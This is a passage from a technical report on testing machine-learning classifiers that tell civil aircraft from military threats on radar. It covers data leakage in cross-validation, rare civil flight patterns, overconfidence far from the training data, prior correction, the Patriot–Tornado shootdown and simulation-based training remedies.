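Their standard test was ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the maps at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. They then sorted the maps by time before dividing them, and finally held back all the maps from 21 February.

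| Test maps | Classes | Accuracy on validation maps from the training recordings | Accuracy on test maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random parts | 19 | 80% | 80% |
| Ten parts in order of time | Up to 19 | 81% | 27% |
| All of 21 February | 5 | 90% | 39% |

The random split had put maps of the same aircraft, recorded moments apart, in both the training and test sets. Sorting by time kept most of these neighbouring maps together, and accuracy fell by 53 percentage points. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation had not revealed the problem.

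The held-out day looks easier than the time-sorted test only because it had fewer classes. Just five classes appeared in all the sets, and almost 40% of the maps showed a Boeing 737-800. A program that labelled every map "737-800" would have scored about as well as the network.

A further experiment showed that the near copies had helped the network only with recordings it had already seen. The radar had one mode that followed a single aircraft and produced maps in quick succession, and another that kept scanning for other aircraft between looks. Raudberget and Sandberg removed the maps from the single-aircraft mode, which left 42,718, and then kept only one in five of those. Accuracy on validation maps fell from 65% to 53%, but accuracy on the held-out day stayed at 37%.

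### Background instead of aircraft

Raudberget and Sandberg used an occlusion test to find which parts of a map the network relied on. They set a patch of 11 frequency channels by 3 range bins to the map's lowest value, recorded the probability the network gave the correct class, and repeated this with the patch in every position. If the probability drops when the patch covers an area, the network was probably using that area.

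Raudberget and Sandberg used a patch to cover parts of two maps that the network had classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. On a map from the training set, covering the background made little difference. On a map from the held-out day, the network's confidence fell sharply when the patch was far from the aircraft, including about ten bins (roughly a kilometre) away, where very little of the aircraft's own echo should appear. Two maps are a small sample, and the method can miss cases where the network combines several areas, so they also tested the idea by removing background from every map.

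| Range bins in the input | Accuracy on validation maps | Accuracy on the held-out day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 90% | 39% |
| 5 | 92% | 43% |
| 3 | 90% | 47% |
| 1 | 90% | 51% |

The background contains clutter, which is unwanted echo from the ground, rain and other objects. Clutter can look much the same throughout a recording session but different on another day, so a network can use it to recognize the session. With 20 of the 21 bins removed, the network had less clutter to use this way and did better on the new day. Validation accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that would have had no reason to choose the smaller input. A gap of 39 points remained even with one bin, perhaps partly because that bin still contained clutter from around the aircraft.

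Changing to a moving radar had a much larger effect. Raudberget and Sandberg trained the one-bin network on the recordings from all three days, then tested it on 150 maps of an Airbus A320 that a radar had recorded in flight in 2013. The network labelled 0.8% of them correctly, or about one map, although its training data included A320s. Guessing at random among 19 classes would get about 5% right.

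Ground clutter is a likely reason for the network's failure. Echoes from the ground have a Doppler shift near zero when the radar is stationary, but when it moves, the shift depends on its speed and the direction of the beam, so the clutter appears in other parts of the map. But all 150 maps showed one type of aircraft, probably on a single flight, and one consistent mistake could have spoiled them all. The test shows that the network failed on that recording, but not how often it would fail across different aircraft.

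### Jet, propeller or no target

The network did much better with broader classes. When Raudberget and Sandberg relabelled the maps as jet, propeller or no target, the network scored 85% on the held-out day, only 4 points below its validation score. Adding 68,958 maps from a different radar, a Saab ground radar, to the training data did not lower the score. It rose to 87%, though the increase may be due to chance.

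Broader classes are generally easier to tell apart. Dale (2023), in *Deep learning for radar classification of drones*, measured nine drone models and reached an F1 score of 0.97 for separating fixed-wing from rotary-wing drones, but only 0.67 for identifying the drone model. "Civil" and "threat" are also broad classes, so the 85% is mildly encouraging for air defence.

Almost 80% of the test maps in Gothenburg showed jets and only 3% showed propeller aircraft. A program that labelled every map "jet" would have scored almost 80%. One that separated aircraft from empty sky and called every aircraft a jet would have scored 97% without recognising any propeller aircraft.

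Raudberget and Sandberg found some evidence that the network also used real features of the aircraft. Micro-Doppler from a jet's engines should help most when the aircraft is flying towards the radar. When they used only aircraft within 15 degrees of head-on, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. But they split these maps at random between training and test sets, so recordings that appeared in both sets may explain part of each score.

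### Holding back whole groups

In a grouped split, the developer puts each group of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The choice of group determines which shortcuts the test can expose.

| Group held back | What a fall in the score can reveal | What training and test data may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Recording day | Reliance on one day's weather, clutter or radar settings | Site, radar and individual aircraft |
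| Site | Reliance on local terrain, clutter or air routes | Radar model and tracking software |
| Individual aircraft | Recognition of particular aircraft instead of their type | Day, site and radar |
| Radar | Reliance on one radar's noise, frequency or tracking software | Site, routes and individual aircraft |

For example, the invented classifier described earlier learned from noisy civil radar tracks and noise-free simulated threats, and it labels any track with an apparent acceleration below about 2.5 m/s² a threat. Civil tracks from that radar show 4.9 m/s² every day, so the classifier still scores 100% when the developer holds back one day's data for testing. If the developer instead holds back data from a more precise radar, with position errors of 15 m instead of 50 m, the civil tracks show an apparent acceleration of only 1.5 m/s² (√6 × 15 / 25). The classifier then labels them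 all as threats, which exposes the shortcut.

The best group to hold out depends on where the classifier will work. If a fixed radar will use a classifier trained on its own recordings, testing on new days matters more than testing on new sites, and a held-out site could make the classifier look worse than it would be in service. A classifier for a mobile radar needs to be tested on new sites. Developers may also have to combine groups, such as day and aircraft, because the same airliner can fly past on both the training and the test days.

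Both classes need to be split this way. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone detection by sound, compared a split by file with one that kept together all clips from the same drone session, and all other sounds from the same source recording or speaker. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of drone clips that a random forest detected fell from 93.7% to 87.5% under the stricter split. For aircraft, splitting the threats carefully but the civil tracks at random would leave a similar leak between the training and test data.

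A grouped test also needs enough groups, however many examples each contains. In Shulman's simulation, with the offset at twice the random error, accuracy on new recordings was uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way with two recordings per class, and 3 points with 32. Raudberget and Sandberg's 120,700 maps came from three days, so their held-out-day score depends heavily on one day in February. *Rad-R* (2026) presents a dataset for diagnosing radar faults, collected on one day with one device. It acknowledges that the data cannot support a rigorous test on a new day or device, and calls the score from splitting each recording into an earlier and a later part a "confounded upper bound".

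### Recent tests on unfamiliar recordings, objects and places

Scores can stay high even when developers hold back whole recordings. In *FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) classified six drone models from measured micro-Doppler. They had three recordings of each drone model and held back one at a time. The average F1 score was 98.35%. However, all the recordings used the same radar settings, at nominal distances of 8 to 12 m, so the held-back recordings were probably very similar to the training recordings.

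Yang and colleagues then chose recordings with more varied radar settings, and the average accuracy fell only to 96.8%. Most of the errors came from one recording of a DJI Mavic 2, where the network labelled 40% of the test pieces as a DJI Phantom, though it made no mistakes in another recording of the Mavic 2. An operator who met the drone under the conditions of the first recording would get much lower accuracy than the average. Also, two of the six drone models were recorded with a combination of frequency band and pulse timing that was used for no other model, so the network could have recognised those two by the radar settings.

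Published archives often lack the records that a grouped split needs. Karahan and Şanlıöz (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, examined 4,849 radar images of rotors, a quadcopter and a mechanical bird. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 97.7% with a random split and 88.6% when they held back the last files in each class. Images with consecutive file numbers were more alike than images in a random order. But the archive does not identify recording sessions, so Karahan and Şanlıöz could not tell whether the order reflected the day, the distance or something else. The gap in accuracy remained when they removed all the bird images, which had been saved at half the width and height of the others, so this difference in size does not explain it.

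Using separate recordings for training and testing does not test a classifier on unfamiliar kinds of object. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones observed from another aircraft, assigns 68 recordings to training, 15 to validation and 26 to testing. But all 15 drone labels appear in each set, so the standard test includes no new kind of drone.

A classifier can score considerably lower on individual objects it was not trained on, even when they are of a familiar kind. *UniqueShip* (2026) describes classifiers that identify a ship's class from underwater sound. When researchers put all the recordings of each ship in either the training set or the test set, F1 scores fell by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 points on another. The difference may be partly because the conventional split had randomly divided longer recordings in the first dataset and short segments in the second. We cannot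 use results from ship noise to estimate the drop for aircraft radar, but an opponent's aircraft will normally be one the classifier has never encountered.

Experiments on people show how much the choice of input can affect accuracy in new places. *Ambiguity-Resolved Micro-Doppler Construction for Asynchronous Bistatic Sensing* (2026) reports 94.6% accuracy in recognising human movement in new environments with one representation of the signal and 54.3% with another. *DGSense* (2025) reports 87.8% for recognising activities at new locations with millimetre-wave radar and ordinary training. These tests covered short distances and included no aircraft, but clutter and reflections also change when an air-surveillance radar moves to a new site.

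### When every threat is simulated

A grouped split can only rearrange the data a developer has. Suppose the developer has 100 days of measured civil tracks and a simulator for missiles. Holding back 20 days tests how often the classifier raises false alarms on new days. But every missile in the test still comes from the simulator, so the test cannot measure how many real missiles the classifier would miss.

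Holding out one type of missile tests the classifier only on another simulated missile. Training on one simulator's tracks and testing on another's is stricter, because it can expose artifacts that only one simulator produces. But both simulators may omit the same effects, such as the radar's noise or the smoothing in its tracker.

The developer cannot solve this by holding out a data source, because all the threat tracks are simulated. Putting every simulated track in either the training set or the test set leaves the other set with no threats.

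A few measured threat tracks may not be enough either. All 16 heavy rockets in the Saab artillery data came from one series of firings, so a split by series would put them all in training or all in testing. An armed force could record one of its own missiles or target drones and keep those tracks out of training. Recall on those tracks would be measured, but it would apply only to that weapon on the paths it flew in the trial.

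## How does a classifier treat civil flights unlike those it was trained on?

A lawful civil flight is unusual if its motion or radar signature is rare in the training data. The classifier labels such a flight according to the training examples it most resembles, and in a threat classifier those may be simulated missiles. Testing on whole days of civil recordings held back from training covers mostly ordinary flights, because unusual ones are rare on any day.

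### Kinds of unusual civil flight

| Flight | What is rare about it | Threat that can share the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency descent | Fast, sustained loss of height from cruise | Diving aircraft or missile |
| Police or survey orbit | Continuous turning over a small area | Loitering drone, military surveillance aircraft |
| Firefighting | Repeated low passes, often over hills | Low-flying cruise missile or attack aircraft |
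| Parachute drop | Steep climb and steeper descent over one airfield | Diving aircraft or drone |
| Aerobatics | Acceleration of several g, rapid changes of heading and height | Fighter in combat |
| Test flight | Abrupt, repeated changes of speed and height | Manoeuvring military aircraft |
| Very high business jet | Cruise at up to about 15,500 m, above nearly all airliners | High-altitude reconnaissance aircraft |
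| Civil drone | Low speed, hovering, small radar cross-section | Small attack drone |

Some civil flights resemble military threats in only one or two features. A parachute aircraft descends steeply but flies far more slowly than most missiles, so a classifier that also uses speed can tell them apart. Flights that share several features with a threat are harder to classify. For example, a large survey drone can have the same size, speed and height as a propeller-driven attack drone.

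Some lawful flight patterns, such as emergency descents, are very rare. When a cabin loses pressure, the pilots usually descend quickly to about 10,000 feet (3,000 m), which takes less than four minutes from 35,000 feet at 35 m/s. *Reference datasets for in-flight emergency situations* collects flights recorded by OpenSky's receivers between January 2018 and January 2020 that transmitted 7700, the code for a general emergency. Traffic-viz's *Analysing in-flight emergencies using big data* examines this collection and lists only 31 flights with a known cabin pressure problem or cracked windshield. OpenSky recorded tens of millions of flights in those two years, so its archive contains roughly one such flight per million.

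The true rate is higher, because the compilers had to find the cause of each emergency on Twitter or an aviation news site, and because some crews never set the code. Flightradar24's *Are flights squawking 7700 more often?* counted an average of 36 uses of the code a week between December 2022 and March 2024. In one exception it describes, the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 did not set the code after a door plug blew out, because they were already talking to air traffic control. After a decompression, crews who do set it may wait until the aircraft is level again, according to Flightradar24. An operator could therefore see the whole descent without any emergency code to explain it.

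Orbits are more common, but still scarce. In *Shape Analysis of Flight Trajectories Using Neural Networks*, Gingrass, Singham and Atkinson (2021) sorted 17,416 civil flights from October 2016 by shape. They found 43 single loops, 15 multiple loops, 77 figure-eights and 46 flights that went out and came straight back, together about 1% of the total. They also kept only positions at least two minutes apart, which blurs the tightest orbits, since an aircraft circling at 60 m/s with a radius of 1 km completes a lap in 105 seconds.

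### Rare shapes in the training data

An earlier study from the same institution, the US Naval Postgraduate School, did include some unusual flights in its training data. In *Classifying ADS-B Trajectory Shapes Using a Dense Feed-Forward Neural Network*, Gingrass (2020) trained a network to sort flights into nine shapes from their curvature and changes of heading. The network labelled 71% of 2,184 test flights correctly, but 68% of the test flights were straight, so labelling every flight "straight" would have been almost as accurate.

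The F1 score, averaged over the nine shapes with equal weight, was only 0.33. In ten-fold cross-validation, accuracy was 70% and the average F1 score dropped to 0.25. The network identified none of the 55 figure-eights in that test.

These are the results for the original 2,184 flights:

| True shape | Flights | Labelled correctly | Labelled "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,495 | 1,416 | 1,416 |
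| Straight with a small deviation | 266 | 85 | 165 |
| Sinusoidal | 176 | 25 | 98 |
| Parabola | 134 | 0 | 113 |
| Switchback | 46 | 8 | 21 |
| Single loop | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Out and back | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Figure-eight | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple loops | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The network often labelled gently curving flights as straight, which is the safest guess when most flights are straight. Of the 67 flights that returned to their starting point, it labelled only one as straight, but it gave the correct shape for just 26. It could distinguish these flights from ordinary ones but had too few examples to learn their shapes.

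This difference matters for air defence. None of the nine shapes was a threat, so an error here only confused one civil shape with another. But if nearly all the looping tracks in a training set were simulated drones, a classifier could recognise that a sightseeing flight was not an ordinary airliner and then label it a threat because of its loops.

The 2021 study did better on rare shapes, with an average F1 score of 0.62. Gingrass and colleagues used more features and gave errors on rare shapes more weight in training. They also had one person label all the flights, after finding that two people had disagreed on 21.5% of an earlier sample. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much each one helped. The rare shapes also remained very rare in the test set, which had four single loops and two multiple loops.

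### Why a classifier must choose

Most classifiers have a fixed list of classes. They compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)]

Here s_i is the score for class i and K is the number of classes. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even when the object belongs to none of the classes. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them.

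The classifier in *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics*, for example, predicts an object's motion three times, as if it were a quadcopter, a fixed-wing drone and a helicopter, and measures the error of each prediction. It multiplies each error by −10 to get a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If a track produces errors of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, the classifier gives "quadcopter" a probability of 99.3%. If an unfamiliar object produces errors of 5.1, 5.6 and 6.1, all three predictions are poor, but "quadcopter" still gets 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the errors, so they don't show that none of the three types fits.

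Gingrass and colleagues tested this situation with real flights. They trained their 2021 network only on the 4,880 flights that clearly fitted one of the nine shapes, then gave it the other 12,536, including about 2,000 they considered truly anomalous. The network labelled 42% of the anomalous flights as one of the three ordinary one-way shapes. The average probability it gave its chosen shape ranged from 65% to 92% across shapes, and it labelled one odd flight "sinusoidal" with a probability of 96.3%.

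The network's confidence was still somewhat useful for identifying anomalous flights. When it labelled an anomalous flight "straight", the average probability was 79%, compared with 95% for clear test flights with the same label. But for "sinusoidal", its most common label for anomalous flights, the average was 83%, higher than the 79% for clear test flights. A simple rule that flagged low probabilities would have caught some anomalous flights and missed many others.

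### Confidence far from the data

Confidence can increase as a track becomes less like the training examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of neural network. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions and uses a linear formula in each one. An input moved far enough in almost any direction ends up in a region that extends to infinity, where a single linear formula applies. As the input moves farther in that direction, the differences between scores keep growing, and the probability of one class approaches 100%.

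Suppose a classifier uses only speed and was trained on airliners at 230 m/s as civil tracks and simulated missiles at 300 m/s as threats. It calculates the log-odds of a threat as 0.1 × (speed − 265). It then assigns an airliner at 230 m/s a 97% probability of being civil, and an attack drone at 50 m/s a probability of being civil above 99.9999%. The classifier is much more confident about the drone than about the airliners, although its training data contained nothing that slow.

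The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit. Real speeds and heights are limited, so it cannot be used to predict how confident a particular network will be about a particular flight. Other classifiers behave differently. A decision tree gives the same probability however far an input moves past the tree's last threshold. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from all of those examples.

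Research on ReLU networks found that neither dividing all the scores by a constant nor refusing to answer when confidence is low would identify unfamiliar inputs. Rejecting unfamiliar tracks therefore takes more than a threshold on the usual output. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class can prevent extreme confidence on such inputs. Both results concern inputs far from the training data, while an unusual civil flight may lie in a gap between the civil and threat examples.

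Drone classifiers have the same difficulty with unfamiliar types. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) notes that conventional methods mistake unknown classes for known ones. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) used simulated data to measure how well a separate detector could flag objects of unknown classes. They trained a network on two quadcopter models, a fixed-wing drone and a bird, then tested with a racing drone and a six-rotor drone that were not in the training data.

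The network's accuracy on familiar types did not indicate how well the system would handle unfamiliar ones. With the best training method, the network identified 91.1% of the known objects correctly, but the detector, which used the network's internal features, had an AUC of only 0.56 for telling unknown objects from known ones. Guessing would give 0.50, and the other three training methods gave 0.45 to 0.51. The two unknown drones formed almost perfectly separate groups in three of the four cases, so the features contained information about how the drones differed from each other, but the detector did not use it to recognise that both were new.

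### The Bayes calculation

A classifier can also be overconfident because the share of threats, called the class prior, is much larger in its training data than in service.

Suppose a flight pattern occurs once in every million civil training tracks and once in every hundred simulated threats. The pattern is then 10,000 times as common among threats (0.01 / 0.000001). Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the prior:

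odds of a threat after seeing the pattern = odds before seeing it × 10,000

If the training data contain equal numbers of civil tracks and threats, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 10,000 to 1, a probability of 99.99%.

Now suppose that in service only one track in a million is a threat. A billion tracks then include 1,000 threats, of which 10 show the pattern, and 999,999,000 civil tracks, of which about 1,000 show it. Only 10 of the roughly 1,010 tracks with the pattern are threats, or about 1%, even though the radar evidence is the same as before.

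| Share of threats among all tracks | Probability of a threat, given the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

If threats are more or less common in service than in the training data, a developer can correct the classifier's odds without retraining it. The corrected odds are the classifier's odds multiplied by the odds of a threat in service and divided by the odds of a threat in the training data. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of threats and non-threats, and one track in a million is a threat in service, the correction divides its odds by about a million.

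The right prior can change quickly. A prior of one in a million might suit a civil airport in peacetime but be far too low during a missile attack. Setting it too low causes missed threats, because a real threat that flies this pattern receives the same 1% threat probability as a civil flight.

Whether 1% is high enough to act on depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to raise a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a threat is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A track at 1% would then justify pointing a camera at the aircraft or calling the pilot, but not firing a missile, which could destroy a civil aircraft if the alarm were false.

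Correcting the prior also cannot fix poor estimates of how common the pattern is. A pattern that occurs in one in a million civil tracks has about a 90% chance of being absent from a training set of 100,000. It would then appear only among the threats, and a flexible classifier might give it a threat probability of 99.999999%, or odds of 100 million to 1. Correcting the prior by dividing those odds by a million leaves 100 to 1, which is still a probability of about 99%.

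The rate of steep descents among civil flights also varies from place to place. A radar beside a parachute centre might record one in every thousand civil tracks. If steep descents still appear in one threat in a hundred, they are only ten times as common among threats. With one threat per million tracks, the probability that a steeply descending track is a threat falls to about 0.001%. A classifier trained on national airline data would not have learned this local rate.

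### How widely the simulated threats range

The other number in the calculation, one in a hundred simulated threats, depends on how the developer programmed the simulation. If the developer spreads dive speeds evenly from 0 to 300 m/s, each 3 m/s band contains one in a hundred of the simulated threats. That figure results from the chosen range and does not measure how often real missiles dive at those speeds.

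Developers have good reason to spread simulated examples widely, since they do not know exactly what they will encounter. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, for instance, generated about 100,000 artificial drone signatures by drawing evenly from blade lengths of 5 to 25 cm and rotor speeds of 50 to 300 turns a second. They used the signatures only to prepare a network for later training, so the set did not have to match how often each design flies. Using such a set directly as a threat class would be riskier, because widely spread threat examples fill the large parts of the range of possible motion that civil data leave empty.

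A hypothetical classifier gives each track the label of the training example with the closest rate of descent. All its civil examples descend at 0 to 15 m/s.

| Rate of descent of the simulated threats | Airliner in an emergency, 35 m/s | Attack drone in a dive, 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 300 m/s | Threat (false alarm) | Threat (correct) |
| Only 200 to 250 m/s | Civil (correct) | Civil (missed threat) |

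When the simulated threats are widely spread, one of them is very close to the emergency airliner's 35 m/s, while the nearest civil example is 20 m/s away, so the classifier raises a false alarm. When the threats are simulated narrowly, both the airliner and the drone are closer to the civil examples than to the threats. The drone is 45 m/s from the nearest civil example and 140 m/s from the nearest threat, so the classifier misses it.

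More features would help in this example, because airliners and drones differ in size and speed. But every added feature creates more combinations that the civil data do not cover. A business jet may match the training flights in speed but not in height, and a survey aircraft may match them in height but not in how much it turns.

### Searching for surveillance aircraft

In 2017, BuzzFeed News used machine learning to search flight-tracking data for government spy planes, a rare class among many ordinary aircraft. The reporter Peter Aldhous describes the method in CJR's *How BuzzFeed News revealed hidden spy planes in US airspace* (2017). He trained a random forest on almost 100 known FBI and Department of Homeland Security aircraft and 500 aircraft chosen at random. The features included turning rate, speed, altitude, flight duration, the area each flight covered, aircraft model and transponder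 code. The model then scored almost 20,000 aircraft from four months of data.

The classifier gave the most weight to turning rate, because spy planes often fly in tight circles. It found aircraft belonging to police forces, the military and military contractors, but it also flagged what Aldhous calls "several skydiving operations" that circled over small areas. The article doesn't give their number or an overall false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell from it how often the classifier made this mistake.

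The random sample may have contained too few parachute aircraft for the program to learn the difference. If 20 of the 20,000 aircraft dropped parachutists, a random sample of 500 would have a 60% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample included some, the two groups might still be hard to separate by turning rate alone.

Known spy planes made up about one in six of the training examples but about one in 200 of the aircraft searched. If those had been the only spy planes, a score of 50% would correspond to a corrected probability of about 2.5%. The search found others, so the right correction is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. This mattered little to BuzzFeed News, because the correction does not change the order of the candidates and the reporters investigated each one individually. An air-defence operator may have only a minute or two to investigate a track.

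Those investigations also found errors in the aircraft's recorded identities. One candidate appeared in the data as a powered parachute and another as a photographer's small drone. Both were U-28A military surveillance aircraft that still transmitted codes from their former civil registrations, which had since passed to other owners. Labelling training data from those codes would have put both aircraft in the civil class.

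In *Using Autoencoders To Learn Interesting Features For Detecting Surveillance Aircraft*, Brooks (2018) used 9,017 one-hour sequences from 41 surveillance aircraft. Brooks trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on this data and used it to pick 10 of the 17 available data fields for a future classifier. The selected fields included latitude and longitude, so a classifier could learn where these particular aircraft operate. Because Brooks did not test a classifier or include any ordinary flights, the study cannot show how many civil orbits such a system would flag.

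An aircraft's location and height can help to explain why it is circling. *Machine Learning Support for Radar-Based Surveillance Systems* describes a program that finds the surveillance turns of NATO's AWACS radar aircraft. The program detects turning by adding up the changes of heading over five minutes. According to the paper, the aircraft's characteristic height distinguishes its circles from those of airliners waiting to land. This works only while other circling aircraft stay away from that height. Strohmeier and colleagues' program had a separate class for civil surveillance aircraft, but it relied on each aircraft's flight history, which a new radar track does not provide.

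### The Patriot and the Tornado

Overly broad threat criteria contributed to a fatal error before machine learning became common in this field. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. This case differs from a classifier misjudging a civil flight because the aircraft was military and Patriot's criteria were programmed by people, not learned from training data.

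The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The system used flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its identification signal. Patriot's criteria for these missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent towards the base.

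The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Such criteria would have reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but Patriot might have missed a missile that Iraq was not known to have. A narrowly simulated threat class has the same drawback.

The broad criteria were one of several contributory factors. The inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the misclassification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's view of other air traffic. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a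 separate US Central Command investigation also attributed the error to a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, and found that the battery crew had followed existing procedures.

The British inquiry also criticised how the Army had prepared Patriot crews. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training focused on recognising generic threats instead of identifying false alarms. The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

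## What can be changed in training?

Engineers could have narrowed Patriot's criteria by rewriting them. A machine-learned classifier has no written criteria, so its developers have to change the training data, how training uses the data, or the answers the classifier may give. The table compares eight such changes by the problems they address.

| Change | Too few threat examples | Different source for each class | Missing civil behaviour |
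|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate both classes through one sensor model | Adds as many as needed | Removes most traces | Adds only what somebody programs |
| Record stand-ins for threats | Adds a few real ones | Removes traces if the same radar records both classes | No help |
| Vary simulator settings | Adds variety | Helps if both classes vary alike | Helps only if civil paths vary too |
| Domain adaptation | No help | Helps if both sources contain both classes in similar shares | No help |
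| Generated examples | Adds numbers | Can add new traces | No help |
| Transfer and few-shot learning | Reduces the number needed | No help | Helps once somebody records a few such flights |
| Reweighting | Makes existing ones count for more | No help | Makes recorded rare flights count for more |
| An "unknown" answer | No help | No help | Can withhold a wrong label |

### One sensor model for both classes

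The most direct way to remove source confounding is to simulate the civil flights too. The developer generates a path for every object, calculates how strongly it would reflect the radar signal at each moment, adds measurement errors and missed detections, and runs the result through the tracking software. Noise, gaps and smoothing then look the same in both classes.

One suitable simulator is CoRaSi, described in *Quality of Service Based Radar Resource Management for Navigation and Positioning* (2023). The German research institute Fraunhofer FHR built it to study how radars divide their time between tasks. It includes a full tracker and calculates each echo's signal-to-noise ratio using radar cross-sections that change with viewing angle.

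The paths are the weak point. CoRaSi's own trajectories come from a few mathematical models, such as constant velocity and ballistic flight. *Stone Soup* (2025) simulates busy airspace around a major airport with ten aircraft that fly straight or turn at fixed rates. The simulation is two-dimensional, so none can make an emergency descent. Each aircraft starts with a random velocity between −200 and 200 m/s along each axis. If every value is equally likely, about 5% of the aircraft start below 50 m/s, too slow for an airliner to stay in the air. This traffic was meant for testing a tracker and would make a poor civil class for a threat classifier.

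Adding more rules doesn't guarantee realistic flights. Olsson and Wagné (2024), in *Automated Simulation Environment for Enhanced Radar Technology Learning*, built a simulator for teaching new staff at Saab. Its aircraft had limits on speed and turn rate and a rule for steering away from terrain, but one that started too close to a mountain flew in a spiral inside it.

A developer can keep more of the variety in real civil flights by taking their paths from archived ADS-B broadcasts and simulating only the radar. If the radar error is 50 m and the ADS-B error is 2 m, the combined error is √(50² + 2²), or 50.04 m, so the ADS-B error adds almost nothing. If the radar error is only 3 m, the combined error is 3.6 m, and a classifier might detect the extra 20%. The developer also has to fill gaps in the broadcasts without smoothing the flight, and needs a radar cross-section model for each civil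 aircraft. The training data will still lack flights that were never archived.

Using the same sensor model for both classes also does not close the sim-to-real gap. If the model's noise is wrong, the classifier may lose accuracy on both classes when it runs on live radar data.

### Stand-ins and a second radar

Armed forces can fly target drones or their own missiles or aircraft on threat-like paths and record them with the radar that will use the classifier. If the same radar records civil traffic on the same days, both classes have the same noise and tracker settings.

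Researchers who study small drones already collect data this way. *MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026), a survey of drone detection with mobile-phone signals, describes a team that recorded real echoes from rotor drones and birds because simulated datasets were too limited, producing 10,000 spectrograms of each. Cruise missiles are much harder to obtain than drones or birds, but the principle of measuring both classes with one system still applies.

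Real recordings of both classes are not enough if the two classes come from different sources. *DroneShield-AI* includes a sound-based drone detector that scored 98.1% on real recordings. A simple program using four statistics scored 93.3% on the same recordings. The sounds without drones came from collections of speech and environmental noise, so a program could score well by recognising which collection a recording came from.

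Target-drone flights over a single military range create a similar problem. Flying an ordinary light aircraft along the same route would give the civil class the same background.

A second radar helps if it records both classes, because the noise then varies without predicting the class. If it records only the stand-ins, it creates a new source trace. The evidence that a second radar improves results on aircraft is weak, since the extra ground-radar data in the Gothenburg experiment made little difference.

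Scarce real measurements may be more useful for adjusting a simulator or checking a classifier than for training one. Camus and colleagues reached this conclusion after training networks only on simulated images of ground vehicles. They repeated their work on a second set of measurements with different targets, a different radar and different viewing angles. The team that produced the simulations and trained the networks never saw the test data, and the results were similar. A developer with a dozen target-drone flights therefore has good reason to keep most of them for testing.

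### Varying the simulator

A simulator's settings are always partly wrong. In domain randomisation, the developer varies them randomly between training examples so that the classifier cannot rely on any single value. If the variation is wide enough, the real radar may look like one more variation. *mmExpert* (2025), a study of radar sensing of people, varies the viewing angle, antenna beam width, background noise and signal scaling. The main advantage, as *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) points out, is that training needs no measured data, so the method can be used even for a missile that nobody has recorded.

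Most of the radar evidence comes from images of ground vehicles. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reported 75% accuracy on measured images after training on simulated ones, compared with at most 54% for earlier methods using the same simulated data. The improvement came from combining randomisation with adversarial training, which adds small disturbances chosen to cause as many errors as possible.

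*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of varying the ground surface in simulated training images. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the surface changes the vehicle's signature. The team simulated 21,600 images of vehicles and repeated each one with 30 different surfaces. Ignoring this variety could reduce accuracy on measured images by more than 4 points. Training on all 648,000 images gave 87% accuracy, only about a point more than the 86% from the original set. The extra variety was therefore more useful for protecting against a poor choice of surface than for raising the best score. One graphics card produced all the images in less than four hours.

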